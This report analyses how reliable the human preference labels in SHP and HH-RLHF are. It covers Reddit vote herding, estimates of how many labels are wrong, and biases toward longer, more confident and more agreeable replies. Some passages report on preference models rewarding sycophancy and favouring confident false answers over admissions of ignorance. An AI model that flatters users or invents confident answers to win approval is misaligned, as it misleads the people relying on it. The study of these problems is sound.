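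*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports an experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program voted at random on new posts and comments after delays of up to an hour. It recorded their scores four days later, and the researchers subtracted the program's votes. The analysis covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

| Artificial vote | Final score of posts | Final score of comments |
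|---|---|---|
| Up | 11% higher | No significant change in the average |
| Down | 5% lower | 37% lower |

For comments, this is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result. Glenski and Weninger attribute this to Reddit showing only the top 200 comments by default, so a single down-vote in a busy thread can hide a comment before anyone can offset the vote. The averages are also less reliable than they look, because a few comments with huge scores dominate them. Tests that compared the whole distribution of scores did find that up-votes affected comments' scores, mostly when the vote came early.

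Both experiments found that one early vote can alter a comment's final score, but neither measured how often this changes which of two comments scores higher. As a rough guide, the average boost of 25% from the 2013 experiment would raise the stain comment from 166 to about 208, far short of 340, but it would lift a comment scoring 100 above one scoring 110. Herding is therefore most likely to flip labels where the score ratio is close to 1, although some comments must gain far more than the average.

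### Comments that more people saw

Under the timing rule, the preferred comment had no more time to collect votes than the other, but it could still have had more readers. Reddit sorts comments by votes, so a comment that gets ahead moves up the page and more people read it.

Suppose 400 people read an early comment and 10% of them upvote it, giving it 40 votes. A later comment happens to get upvotes from its first few readers and rises to the top, where 2,000 people see it. If 5% of them upvote it, it has 100 votes. SHP would record the later comment as preferred, although its readers were half as likely to upvote it. The dataset doesn't include how many people read each comment, so nobody can correct for this afterwards.

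Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment in which Lerman and Hogg had users rate the same kind of posts under different sorting systems. Random order gave the least biased ratings, while sorting by popularity gave very inconsistent results because small early differences grew. Voters may not notice these effects. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger also cite, Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on how they voted.

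### Votes for something other than help

Reddit users can vote for a comment because it is funny or kind, or because they agree with it. They seem to have given the raspberry-stain comment its 166 points mostly for its charm. In changemyview, which supplies 41,646 pairs, more than a tenth of SHP, users ask others to argue them out of an opinion. Voters there may favour the most persuasive argument, or the one they already believed. The difference in length between two comments also helps to predict the label.

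Stanford warns on the dataset card that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources. It names askhistorians as an exception, since moderators there expect citations, but that subreddit supplies under 1% of the pairs. Medical, veterinary and legal questions supply about 9%, and many voters presumably have no training in those fields. A confident answer that sounds right to a layperson can easily outscore a correct one that sounds unhelpful, such as advice to see a lawyer before signing anything. Stanford does not estimate how often this happens.

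Adding more votes does not solve these problems if most voters share the same taste for jokes.

The voters are not representative of the public. Stanford cites Pew Research Center survey data showing that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, but it has no figures for individual subreddits. Voters are also a self-selected subset of readers, and most comments in Glenski and Weninger's sample received no votes.

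### SteamSHP and its 72.8%

To show that models can learn from SHP, its creators trained two reward models, both called SteamSHP, on SHP and helpfulness data from HH-RLHF. They used about a third of the available pairs, mainly those with a score ratio of at least 2. The larger model, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-XL*, has 3 billion parameters and predicts 72.8% of the test labels correctly. The smaller one has 780 million parameters and predicts 72.0% correctly.

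The 72.8% is best read as the share of all test pairs that the model got right, because weighting each source by its number of test pairs gives that figure. The documentation labels it "unweighted", but a simple average over the 18 subreddits and HH-RLHF would be 73.9%. The 72.8% excludes about a tenth of the test data, which was too long for the model. Accuracy ranges from 67% on askbaking to 81% on legaladvice.

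Random guessing would score 50%, so votes follow patterns that a model can find in the text. Stanford warns that a model trained on cooking preferences does poorly on questions about cars, which suggests that it partly learns what each community likes rather than a general idea of helpfulness.

The remaining 27.2% is not SHP's noise rate, because it mixes the model's mistakes with errors in the labels. Let *a* be the share of pairs on which the model picks the truly better comment. If a share ε of the labels are flipped at random, then

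measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

If no labels are flipped, the model's true accuracy, *a*, is 72.8%. If the share of flipped labels, ε, is 20%, the same score means that *a* is 88%. Even a perfect model could not score above 1 − ε, so random flips could affect at most about 27% of the test labels.

That limit disappears if the errors are systematic. A model that has learned that voters like jokes gets credit for each joke it correctly predicts will win. The documentation includes a possible example. Someone has received 50 pounds of limes instead of 5. One reply suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities, and the other is "Lime marmalade lol". Stanford NLP's SteamSHP-Large, the smaller model despite its name, picks the marmalade, while SteamSHP-XL picks the freezing. One example doesn't show that the smaller model favours jokes, and marmalade is a reasonable use for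 limes. Either way, the accuracy figure can't show whether a model has learned to recognise useful answers or popular ones.

### SHP and HH-RLHF compared

| | SHP | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Public pairs | 385,563 | 169,352 |
| Authors of the replies | Reddit users | Early Anthropic models, with some edits by workers |
| Prompt | A single post | A conversation, often with several turns |
| Basis of the label | Votes by an unknown number of readers | Usually one worker's choice |
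| Instructions to the judges | None about comparing replies | Pick the more helpful or the more harmful reply |
| Intended quality | Helpfulness | Helpfulness and harmlessness, in separate splits |
| Evidence of strength in the files | Both scores | None |
| Likely shared errors | Herding, uneven exposure, popular but unhelpful answers | Unchecked claims, arbitrary choices between harmless replies |

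SHP's users can use the scores and timestamps to set aside close pairs or limit how often a comment appears. But Stanford recommends HH-RLHF for data about harm, because it did not design SHP to include the toxic content that a model would need to learn from.

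## How many labels are wrong?

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF run from about 5% to 39%, mainly because they count different things. Nobody has a set of true labels to check the dataset against, so each team has compared the workers' choices with a substitute, such as researchers' opinions or the scores of reward models, and counted the disagreements. A disagreement can mean that the worker was wrong, the substitute was wrong, or the two replies were about equally good.

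### Agreement with Anthropic's researchers

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on 63% of about 320 test pairs (kappa 0.26). Converting this agreement rate into a noise rate requires an assumption about how often the researchers themselves were wrong.

If they were never wrong, every disagreement is a worker's mistake and the noise rate is 37%. If researchers and workers made mistakes independently and equally often, the noise rate ε satisfies

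ε² + (1 − ε)² = 0.63

and solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2 × 0.63 − 1)) / 2 = 0.245

or about 24.5%.

The researchers were probably more reliable than the workers, but not perfect. On OpenAI's summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which by the same formula means that each was wrong on about 16% of pairs. If Anthropic's researchers were equally fallible, the workers' noise rate, w, satisfies

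0.63 = (1 − 0.16)(1 − w) + 0.16w

and comes to about 31%.

All three results are rough. With 320 pairs, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way, so the 24.5% could be anywhere between 20% and 30%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was poor, because their preference model was several points less accurate on these pairs than on the full test set. If agreement on typical pairs were 67%, the 37% would fall to 33% and the 24.5% to 21%. The two calculations that allow for researchers' mistakes could also be too low, because they assume those mistakes are independent of the workers' and so leave out any error the two groups share.

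At least some of the disagreement between the workers and the researchers seems to come from workers choosing erratically rather than having a different idea of what is helpful. Anthropic's largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though its final training used the workers' labels. A model trained on many labels averages out erratic choices but copies consistent ones. But the difference was small, and the model's earlier training on other preference data may have contributed to it.

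Bai and colleagues called their agreement rate poor compared with those of two OpenAI projects, on summarisation and instruction-following. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) quotes 76% for summarisation and 73% for general instruction tasks, presumably from the same two projects. If both sides erred equally and independently, the noise rates would be about 14% and 16%. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic's workers, who often had nothing to check an open-ended conversation against, whereas a summary can be checked against the original post.

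Agreement also depends on what people compare. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two members of the research team judged 50 replies from newly trained models against chosen replies from HH-RLHF's helpful split. They agreed on 80% (kappa 0.58). On 50 comparisons of summaries, the same two people agreed on only 60% (kappa 0.21). The samples are small, but a gap of this size suggests that low agreement is partly due to the pairs being compared, not just the annotators.

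### A committee of eight reward models

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* that researchers pay too little attention to the quality of preference data. They ran eight public reward models on HH-RLHF and counted how many gave the worker's chosen reply the higher score. No model did so for 7.11% of the labels, and only one to three did for a further 18.66%. At least four did for the remaining 74%.

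A unanimous vote against a label is fairly strong evidence of a mistake, but a split vote is much weaker evidence. If two replies were equally good and each model picked one at random, all eight would contradict the label only 0.4% of the time, but between five and seven would do so 36% of the time. The 18.66% therefore probably includes many near-ties, and adding the two groups does not give a noise rate of 26%.

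The eight votes are not independent, either. Five of the models had HH-RLHF in their training data, so they may have learned to repeat the workers' mistakes. Six had trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so even a unanimous vote may partly reflect GPT-4's preferences. Some of the models are also inaccurate. On the hard conversations in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, their accuracy ranged from 50.7% to 76.8%, where guessing would score 50%.

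To understand the votes, the team gave each of 160 pairs to three annotators. These annotators could mark both replies as good or both as bad, which the original workers could not. For pairs where no model's vote matched the label, the annotators also mostly preferred the rejected reply, in both the helpful and harmless splits.

The team identified six sources of unreliability:

- Mislabelling. A user planning dates calls board games a great idea and asks for "any others". The chosen reply talks only about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike and cooking together.
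- Subjective questions with too little context. Asked for more things to do in San Diego, one reply suggests Legoland and the other suggests shopping and craft beer.
- Different criteria. Some people want a direct answer, and others prefer a question that gathers more information first.
- Different thresholds. Two people agree that both replies give weak advice on meeting new people, but one of them likes the wording of one reply enough to prefer it.
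- Harmful advice in both replies, such as two practical ways to cheat in an exam.
- False or irrelevant content in both replies.

Only mislabelling clearly produces a flipped label. Careful people can disagree over subjective questions, criteria and thresholds, and a later section considers whether such disagreement is error. When both replies are bad, the worker may have no good basis for choosing.

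When the three annotators disagreed with each other, the cause was different thresholds in 37% of pairs, different criteria in 29% and subjectivity in 28%. When they agreed that both responses were bad, the main problems were harmful suggestions (39%) and misinformation (36%). "Both bad" pairs were especially common in the harmless split, as expected from how Anthropic collected it.

Mislabelling accounted for 64% of the coded cases that no reward model had supported. That group makes up 7.11% of all pairs, so if the coded cases are typical of it, its mislabelled pairs are about 4.6% of all pairs. One sentence in the study instead describes the 64% as the share of all human mistakes that fall in this group. But the other percentages are shares within a group, so the first reading is more likely.

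Whether a label is wrong is partly a matter of judgment. In one example from Yeh and colleagues, a user asks how best to organise a funeral service after a friend loses a relative. The chosen reply recommends contacting a funeral provider, and the rejected one recommends first finding out whether the friend has already picked a church or funeral home. They count the label as a mistake because the rejected reply shows more respect for the friend. Their reasoning is sensible, but a worker who wanted a direct answer could reasonably disagree.

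None of the six sources covers a bias that the workers, the new annotators and the reward models all share, because such a bias causes no disagreement.

### Estimates from label-cleaning software

The highest estimate for HH-RLHF comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. The paper reports that Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a classifier assigns low probability, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 38.97%.

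The figure may be so high because of how the paper handles pairs. Its method scores replies one at a time, and the sample count is twice the number of public training pairs, so the team probably split each pair into two samples and labelled one good and the other bad. But "chosen" means better than one particular alternative, which the classifier isn't given. If a mediocre reply beat a terrible one, its label is "good", and the software may flag it even though the worker chose correctly.

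The paper's results for other datasets support this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF. The estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP are many times higher. The first three datasets rate each reply separately, so it makes sense to judge a reply alone. HH-RLHF contains no ratings, and SHP's Reddit scores are a poor guide to the quality of an individual comment because they depend partly on how many people saw it.

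A noise rate of 39% is also hard to reconcile with how well models predict the labels. Random flips at that rate would limit any model's accuracy to 61%, but Anthropic's preference model matched 67% to 74% of the labels, depending on the batch. Many of the errors would have to be systematic for the 39% rate to be right.

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows directly how much it matters to split the pairs. Its software, Docta, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar texts in the dataset, and flags a label that conflicts with the labels of those texts. The method relies on similar texts having the same true label.

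Zhu and colleagues first split each pair in the harmless data into two conversations, labelling one harmless and the other harmful. Docta estimated that a truly harmless conversation was about as likely to be labelled "harmful" as "harmless", so the labels carried almost no information. BERT, a small language model, scored 49.72% on test data after training on these labels, no better than chance. Zhu and colleagues mostly blame the splitting, because when both conversations in a pair are harmful, one is still labelled harmless. Docta then flagged 15.11% of the individual labels, using a conservative method.

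The team then kept each pair together and labelled which conversation was more harmful. Docta flagged 5.4% of these pairs. The workers' choices were the same in both experiments, so the change in format alone cut the estimate by almost two thirds.

The 5.4% is more relevant to preference training than the 15.11%, but it may be too low. Docta looks for labels that differ from those of similar pairs, so it misses mistakes that workers made consistently across such pairs. It also assumes that similar pairs should have the same label, which is doubtful here. Two pairs can be similar because both are about burglary, but the shared topic is little help in predicting which final reply is worse in each. People did not fully verify the flagged labels, and the team acknowledges that ranking two harmful or two safe conversations can be subjective.

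Another of the paper's figures, 12.36%, is for Anthropic's separate red-teaming transcripts, which contain no preference pairs, so it does not apply to HH-RLHF.

### New annotators for old pairs

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected new labels for 720 HH-RLHF pairs, half from each split. They gave 33 computer science graduate students an hour of training and had two of them label each pair. The students chose "no preference" 20% of the time. The two labels matched on 59% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.40.

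The 59% looks worse than Anthropic's 63%, but with a third option two people agree by chance less often, about 36% of the time here instead of 50%. The published figures also make it possible to work out how often students agreed when both picked a reply:

- They picked opposite replies on 19% of pairs.
- One student picked a reply and the other had no preference on 22%.
- Since 20% of all answers were "no preference", both students must have given that answer on about 9%.
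- That leaves about 50% on which they picked the same reply.

The two students agreed on 50 of the 69 pairs where both picked a reply, or about 72%. If they were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each was wrong on roughly one in six of those pairs.

The result shows how much an agreement rate can depend on whether people have to choose. It is not an error rate for the original labels, because the study did not compare the new labels with them. The students' task was also different, since Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately gave them general instructions to judge "quality", while the workers on the harmless split had looked for the more harmful reply.

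A second judgement from the same person is also an unreliable check on a label. Each student chose between paired replies and also scored each reply separately, but the preferences implied by the scores matched the choices on only 60% of pairs.

### Comparing the estimates

| Source | What it examined | What it treated as the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | About 320 test pairs | Anthropic's researchers | 37% wrong |
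| Bai and colleagues | The same pairs | Neither side; both assumed equally fallible | 24.5% wrong |
| Yeh and colleagues | HH-RLHF pairs | A unanimous vote of eight reward models | 7.11% contradicted |
| Yeh and colleagues | HH-RLHF pairs | A vote of at least five of the eight | 25.77% contradicted |
| Zhu and colleagues | Harmless split, as pairs | Labels of similar pairs | 5.4% flagged |
| Zhu and colleagues | Harmless split, as single conversations | Labels of similar conversations | 15.11% flagged |
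| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | Apparently single replies | A classifier's predictions | 38.97% flagged |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 720 pairs with new labels | Nothing; two new annotators compared | 19% opposite choices |

The two estimates based on splitting pairs are weak evidence of how often workers chose the wrong reply. Among the other estimates, the low ones mostly count clearly wrong labels, while the high ones include many labels on pairs where the better reply was hard to pick.

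A reasonable guess is that around 5% of labels are obvious mistakes. The committee and Docta both reach about that figure by quite different methods, though both can miss widely shared errors and Docta's figure covers only the harmless split. A careful second judge would reverse many more labels, probably between 20% and 37% based on Anthropic's check. Some of those reversals would be matters of taste. The committee's 25.77% falls within that range but shouldn't count as confirmation, because the committee's models had partly learned from the same labels.

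The lower figure is the relevant one for removing obvious mistakes, while the higher range is a better guide to how far to trust a single label. A later section covers the cleaning methods based on these estimates.

### SHP's error rate

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of SHP's error rate. The closest is another result from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, in which Cleanlab flagged 169,809 of 355,456 samples (47.77%). That sample count matches neither the dataset's published total nor its training set, so it is unclear what data the team tested.

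If the team judged comments one at a time, the method suits SHP even less than HH-RLHF, because a comment can win one comparison and lose another. In the earlier four-comment example, the 11 o'clock comment beat the 10 o'clock one and lost to the 12 o'clock one. Splitting those pairs would label the 11 o'clock comment good once and bad once. The software could flag one of those labels as an error even though both comparisons were right.

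The 47.77% also can't be a rate of random flips in the pair labels, since SteamSHP-XL's accuracy limits that rate to about 27%.

Researchers who use SHP often assume that pairs with close scores are less reliable. *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (2023), for example, kept only pairs with a score ratio of at least 3, to reduce noise. The assumption is reasonable, but the filter does not measure how many labels were wrong before or after filtering.

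Training results are weak, indirect evidence of labelling error. Banerjee and colleagues found that language models trained on SHP did worse than the same models without that training. Limiting the data to certain subjects and removing duplicates did not fix this. Wrong labels could be one cause, but so could the style of the comments. The team first trained the models to imitate SHP's preferred comments, then had an AI judge compare their answers with replies from HH-RLHF. A model that had learned to write like a Reddit user might lose that comparison even if every SHP label were correct.

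To check the labels directly, people would have to read both comments in a random sample of pairs and decide which is more helpful, without seeing the scores. Those judging the medical, legal and engineering questions would need to know the subject.

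## Which features of a reply mislead annotators?

Ghafouri and colleagues warn that annotators who are short of time may rely on superficial features. Someone comparing two answers about mortgage law can see at a glance which is longer, tidier and more confidently worded, but might need half an hour to find out which is correct. When each reply has both strengths and weaknesses, people tend to judge by whichever quality stands out.

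A feature can predict the label without misleading annotators. If longer replies usually win, this may be because they usually contain more useful information. To show a bias, researchers have to change the feature while keeping the content the same, or compare annotators' judgments with a more careful check. The best such experiments used other data, so much of the evidence from HH-RLHF and SHP is only correlational.

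### Length

In HH-RLHF's helpful split, the chosen replies are about a tenth longer than the rejected ones. To measure how much length reveals about the label, Zhang and colleagues used a quantity called usable information in *Data Checklist*. They trained a small language model, T5-base, to predict which reply people preferred, once with some piece of evidence and once with a blank input. The usable information is the improvement that the evidence brings:

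usable information = average of log₂ (probability given to the true label with the evidence / probability without it)

A model that was always right would gain 1 bit per pair over a coin toss, while one that was right 65% of the time, and equally reliable on every pair, would gain only 0.066 bits.

The team measured length as the difference in word count between the two replies. To remove length as a clue, they repeated the shorter reply until it was as long as the other.

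| Evidence given to the model | SHP | HH-RLHF, helpful base batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both replies in full | 0.117 bits | – |
| Only the difference in length | 0.066 bits | 0.037 bits |
| Full text, beyond what length alone provides | 0.069 bits | 0.079 bits |
| Both replies, made equally long | 0.031 bits | – |

Length predicts the label in both datasets. The 0.066 bits for SHP correspond to a rule that is right about 65% of the time, and the 0.037 bits for HH-RLHF to one that is right about 61% of the time. But the text contains further information in both cases. Adding the second and third rows gives what the model could use in total, 0.135 bits for SHP and 0.116 for HH-RLHF. Length supplies about half of the first total and a third of the second. (The SHP total is higher than the 0.117 bits for the full text alone, perhaps because a small model makes better use of length when it doesn't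 have to count the words itself.)

The last row is harder to interpret. Usable information in SHP falls by almost three quarters when the replies are made equally long by repeating text, but such repetition is unusual and may also have made the model's predictions worse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that length matters more in data from the web than in data from crowdworkers. This is probably partly because Reddit comments range from one line to an essay, while two replies from similar models tend to be similar in length.

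These figures don't show that length misled annotators, because a longer reply is sometimes better. If a user asks how to descale a kettle, a reply that gives the amount of vinegar, the soaking time and a reminder to rinse is better than "use vinegar". If the user asks whether 91 is a prime number, "No, it's 7 times 13" is complete, and three more paragraphs on the history of prime numbers would waste the user's time. An annotator who chose the longer reply in either case would add to the same correlation between length and preference.

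People seem to stop rewarding length at some point. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers rate replies to requests for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The ratings rose with length until the replies became repetitive.

Zhang and colleagues also took 199,000 SHP pairs and dropped every pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, which left 110,000. Compared with a model trained on all the pairs, a model trained with DPO on the remaining ones was only 0.11% less accurate at predicting the preferred comments in unfiltered test data. Its replies averaged 57 words instead of 109. Including the dropped pairs therefore made the model write longer replies but did little else to help it predict votes. The experiment doesn't establish that the shorter replies were better.

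### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on tone. They instructed five language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Other versions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no style instruction. Crowdworkers who didn't know about the instructions then marked each reply for specific faults, such as factual errors and repetition. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, the researchers also carefully checked a sample of 300 replies themselves.

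The table gives the share of replies that each group marked as faulty, leaving out replies in which the model refused to answer.

| Tone requested | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: crowdworkers | Repetition: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

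The researchers found the most factual errors in the authoritative replies, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The rate at which crowdworkers reported errors was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious replies, but about a tenth of it for authoritative ones. The instructions had told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

It is more surprising that the crowdworkers missed most of the repetition in authoritative replies, because noticing repetition takes no outside knowledge. Besides making unfamiliar facts sound plausible, a confident tone may make people read less critically.

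The researchers' 300 replies were spread over five versions of the instructions, so each percentage is based on only about 50 or 60 replies. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly the difference between 6 errors and 14, and chance could explain some of it. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the crowdworkers' figures come from a larger number of replies, and only a large mistake in the researchers' count would reverse the pattern.

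Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple replies (5.1%) and complex ones (4.4%). The researchers counted fewer errors in the complex replies.

A reply's overall quality can also influence how people judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers passed the check over 97% of the time by rating this reply lower than the other one in the pair. But they also marked the mismatched replies as factually wrong more often, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The team suspects that people form a first impression of a reply and then find faults to match it, a habit that would also benefit fluent, relevant replies.

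These experiments measured whether people noticed errors, which is only indirect evidence of which reply they prefer. A separate group scored overall quality, and their scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68, out of a maximum of 1). Good replies may sound more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues don't claim to know which causes which. Refusals may also explain part of the correlation, since they made up 24% of the replies written in a cautious tone but only 3.5% of the baseline replies.

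None of the replies came from HH-RLHF or SHP. Zhang and colleagues tested a loosely related feature in SHP, the use of rare words, and found that it barely predicted which comment was preferred across the whole dataset (0.006 bits). It was more predictive in a few subreddits that call for specialist knowledge, including askscience and askcarguys. A comment with technical vocabulary may win there because it sounds expert or because an expert wrote it.

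The two groups of judges also prefer different tones. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software that finds the features people favour in a dataset without a predefined list. They found that Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, while HH-RLHF's annotators disliked both. A single correction for "style bias" would therefore make one of the datasets worse.

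### Agreement with the user

The main evidence that HH-RLHF rewards agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy is their term for seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a mistaken belief. They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpful split and asked GPT-4 to compare the two replies on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness, humour and agreement with the user. They then fitted a formula that predicts the worker's choice:

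P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of that feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is a weight estimated from the data. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the score difference split into features, so the weights show which features the workers favoured.

It predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter preference model. No single feature had much influence, since a reply ahead on one feature and level on the others would win at most about 56% of the time.

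Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply annotators chose. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone was an even stronger predictor, which is the closest thing to evidence from HH-RLHF that confidence sways annotators. Truthfulness also made annotators more likely to choose a reply.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, GPT-4 supplied the features, including the judgement of which reply was more truthful, and the method can't separate a real preference for agreement from a preference for something GPT-4 tends to confuse with agreement. Second, the definition of agreement is very broad. If a user says they hate coriander, a reply that offers a recipe without it agrees better with the user's stated preferences and is also the better reply. HH-RLHF's workers were judging answers to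 their own messages, so matching their preferences was often the whole task.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deserved agreement from flattery. They selected 18,060 HH-RLHF comparisons in which the user made a claim. They then used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to judge whether the claim was valid and to score how far each reply agreed with it, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). On a test set of 99 examples, the model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts 92.9% of the time.

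The chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of the HH-RLHF pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The team uses the gap between the two figures, 10.6 percentage points, to measure how much a dataset favours agreement. They also calculated it for different kinds of claim and for two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote between replies from two models, and Community Alignment collected choices from annotators in five countries.

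| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

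In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was strong when the user was right and weak when the user was wrong about morals or relationships. It was also weaker for high-stakes claims (2.9 points) than for low-stakes ones (12.5 points). Much of the agreement that Sharma and colleagues measured was therefore probably appropriate.

The 14.7-point gap on contested moral questions is less reassuring, because the workers leaned towards replies that took the user's side. Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister may need to hear the sister's side.

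Even when annotators are right to prefer a reply that agrees with the user, their labels can mislead a reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the data are right, the model may learn that agreeing is good in general.

The figure for invalid claims is 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which also suggests that people's taste for flattery isn't fixed. The two projects have different users, questions and instructions, any of which might explain the gap. Neither Sharma's team nor Bhattacharjee's tested SHP, where most voters don't know the person who asked and have less reason to want that person flattered.

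### False claims that nobody checks

HH-RLHF's workers often preferred replies with broken web links, but Bai and colleagues don't give a count, so we can't estimate how many labels are wrong for this reason. The workers were presumably at least as likely to miss errors that take longer to check than a link.

Anthropic's preference model had a related weakness. On a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it picked the better reply 86% of the time, while people averaged 75%. In three cases, though, it confidently chose a thorough, sophisticated but misleading reply over one that admitted not knowing the answer.

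In the worst case, the preference model strongly favoured a false explanation of how US presidential elections work over a better reply that apologised for not knowing and suggested Google. The false reply claimed to have looked the question up on a government website and explained the Electoral College in two neat paragraphs. It gave the total number of electors as 270 and the number of votes needed to win as at least 250. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes.

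This example shows what the preference model had learned, but it doesn't record a worker's choice. Anthropic's researchers wrote both replies by hand, while the model was trained only on text from language models, so the example was unlike its training data. Some people would also defend ranking the false reply higher, because most of it is roughly right and "perhaps you can Google it" is unhelpful.

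People also seem to penalise unhelpfulness more than falsehood. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusing a reasonable request lowered a reply's overall quality score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. Movva and colleagues report that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. An annotator who can see that one reply is unhelpful, but can't see that the other is false, will usually pick the false one, and a model trained on such labels learns to guess rather than admit ignorance.

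Sharma and colleagues tested how well people can tell true claims from false ones when both sound convincing. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a language model write two paragraphs about each, one correcting it and one arguing for it. To make the false paragraphs as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 attempts at each and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Five crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, judged each pair. The belief was attributed to someone else, so flattery could not have influenced their judgments.

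The crowdworkers mostly preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. The team ranked difficulty by the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each statement being true. An easy example is that sound can travel through a vacuum, and a hard one is that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States (California does). The researchers accept that a few of their "misconceptions" may be true. Those would probably be among the hard ones, which would exaggerate the trend somewhat.

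The preference model behind Claude 2, whose training data included HH-RLHF pairs, had similar trouble. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false paragraph to the detailed correction 45% of the time. When the correction was a single unexplained line such as "I don't think that's right", the model preferred the false paragraph for 95% of all the misconceptions. A preference for longer replies can therefore favour errors when the false reply is detailed and the correction is brief.

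Participants weren't allowed to look things up, so this tested their unaided judgment rather than normal annotation. HH-RLHF's labelling may have been similar, since Bai and colleagues didn't expect their workers to do much checking. The difficulty trend also matters more as models improve. All these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes that a layperson would notice, so those that remain are more likely to be hard to spot, like the claim about peaches.

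### Position on the screen

An annotator may also favour a reply because of where it appears. Outside researchers can't test this in either dataset. HH-RLHF's files omit screen positions, and Reddit, the source of SHP, sorts replies by votes, so the effect of position can't be separated from herding.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) has some of the best available figures on how the order of replies affects human annotators. Three to five annotators compared each pair of replies. They preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Most of the difference came from cases where the preferred reply was only "slightly better", as one would expect if position mainly affects close decisions.

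The second reply may have won more often because it was better. Wang and colleagues say that stronger models may have written a larger share of the second replies. The annotators also scored each reply separately for helpfulness. The second reply scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, a gap very similar to the one in their preferences. This fits a real difference in quality but doesn't rule out position bias, because the same people made both sets of judgments with both replies in front of them.

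If position caused the whole 5.1-point gap, changing the choice from the second reply to the first in about 2.5% of tasks would remove it, so position would be a minor source of error. AI judges can have a much larger position bias, and it can favour the first reply instead. When *PRIMEAPE* (2026) had AI judges compare the same replies in both orders, the judges chose whichever reply came first 15.0% of the time and whichever came second 4.2% of the time.

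*PerSo* (2026) asked models and human annotators to choose between two persuaders, presented in random order. By chance, the correct answer came second in most of the cases the human annotators saw. Their preference for the second option could therefore reflect good judgment or position bias, and the paper advises caution in interpreting it.

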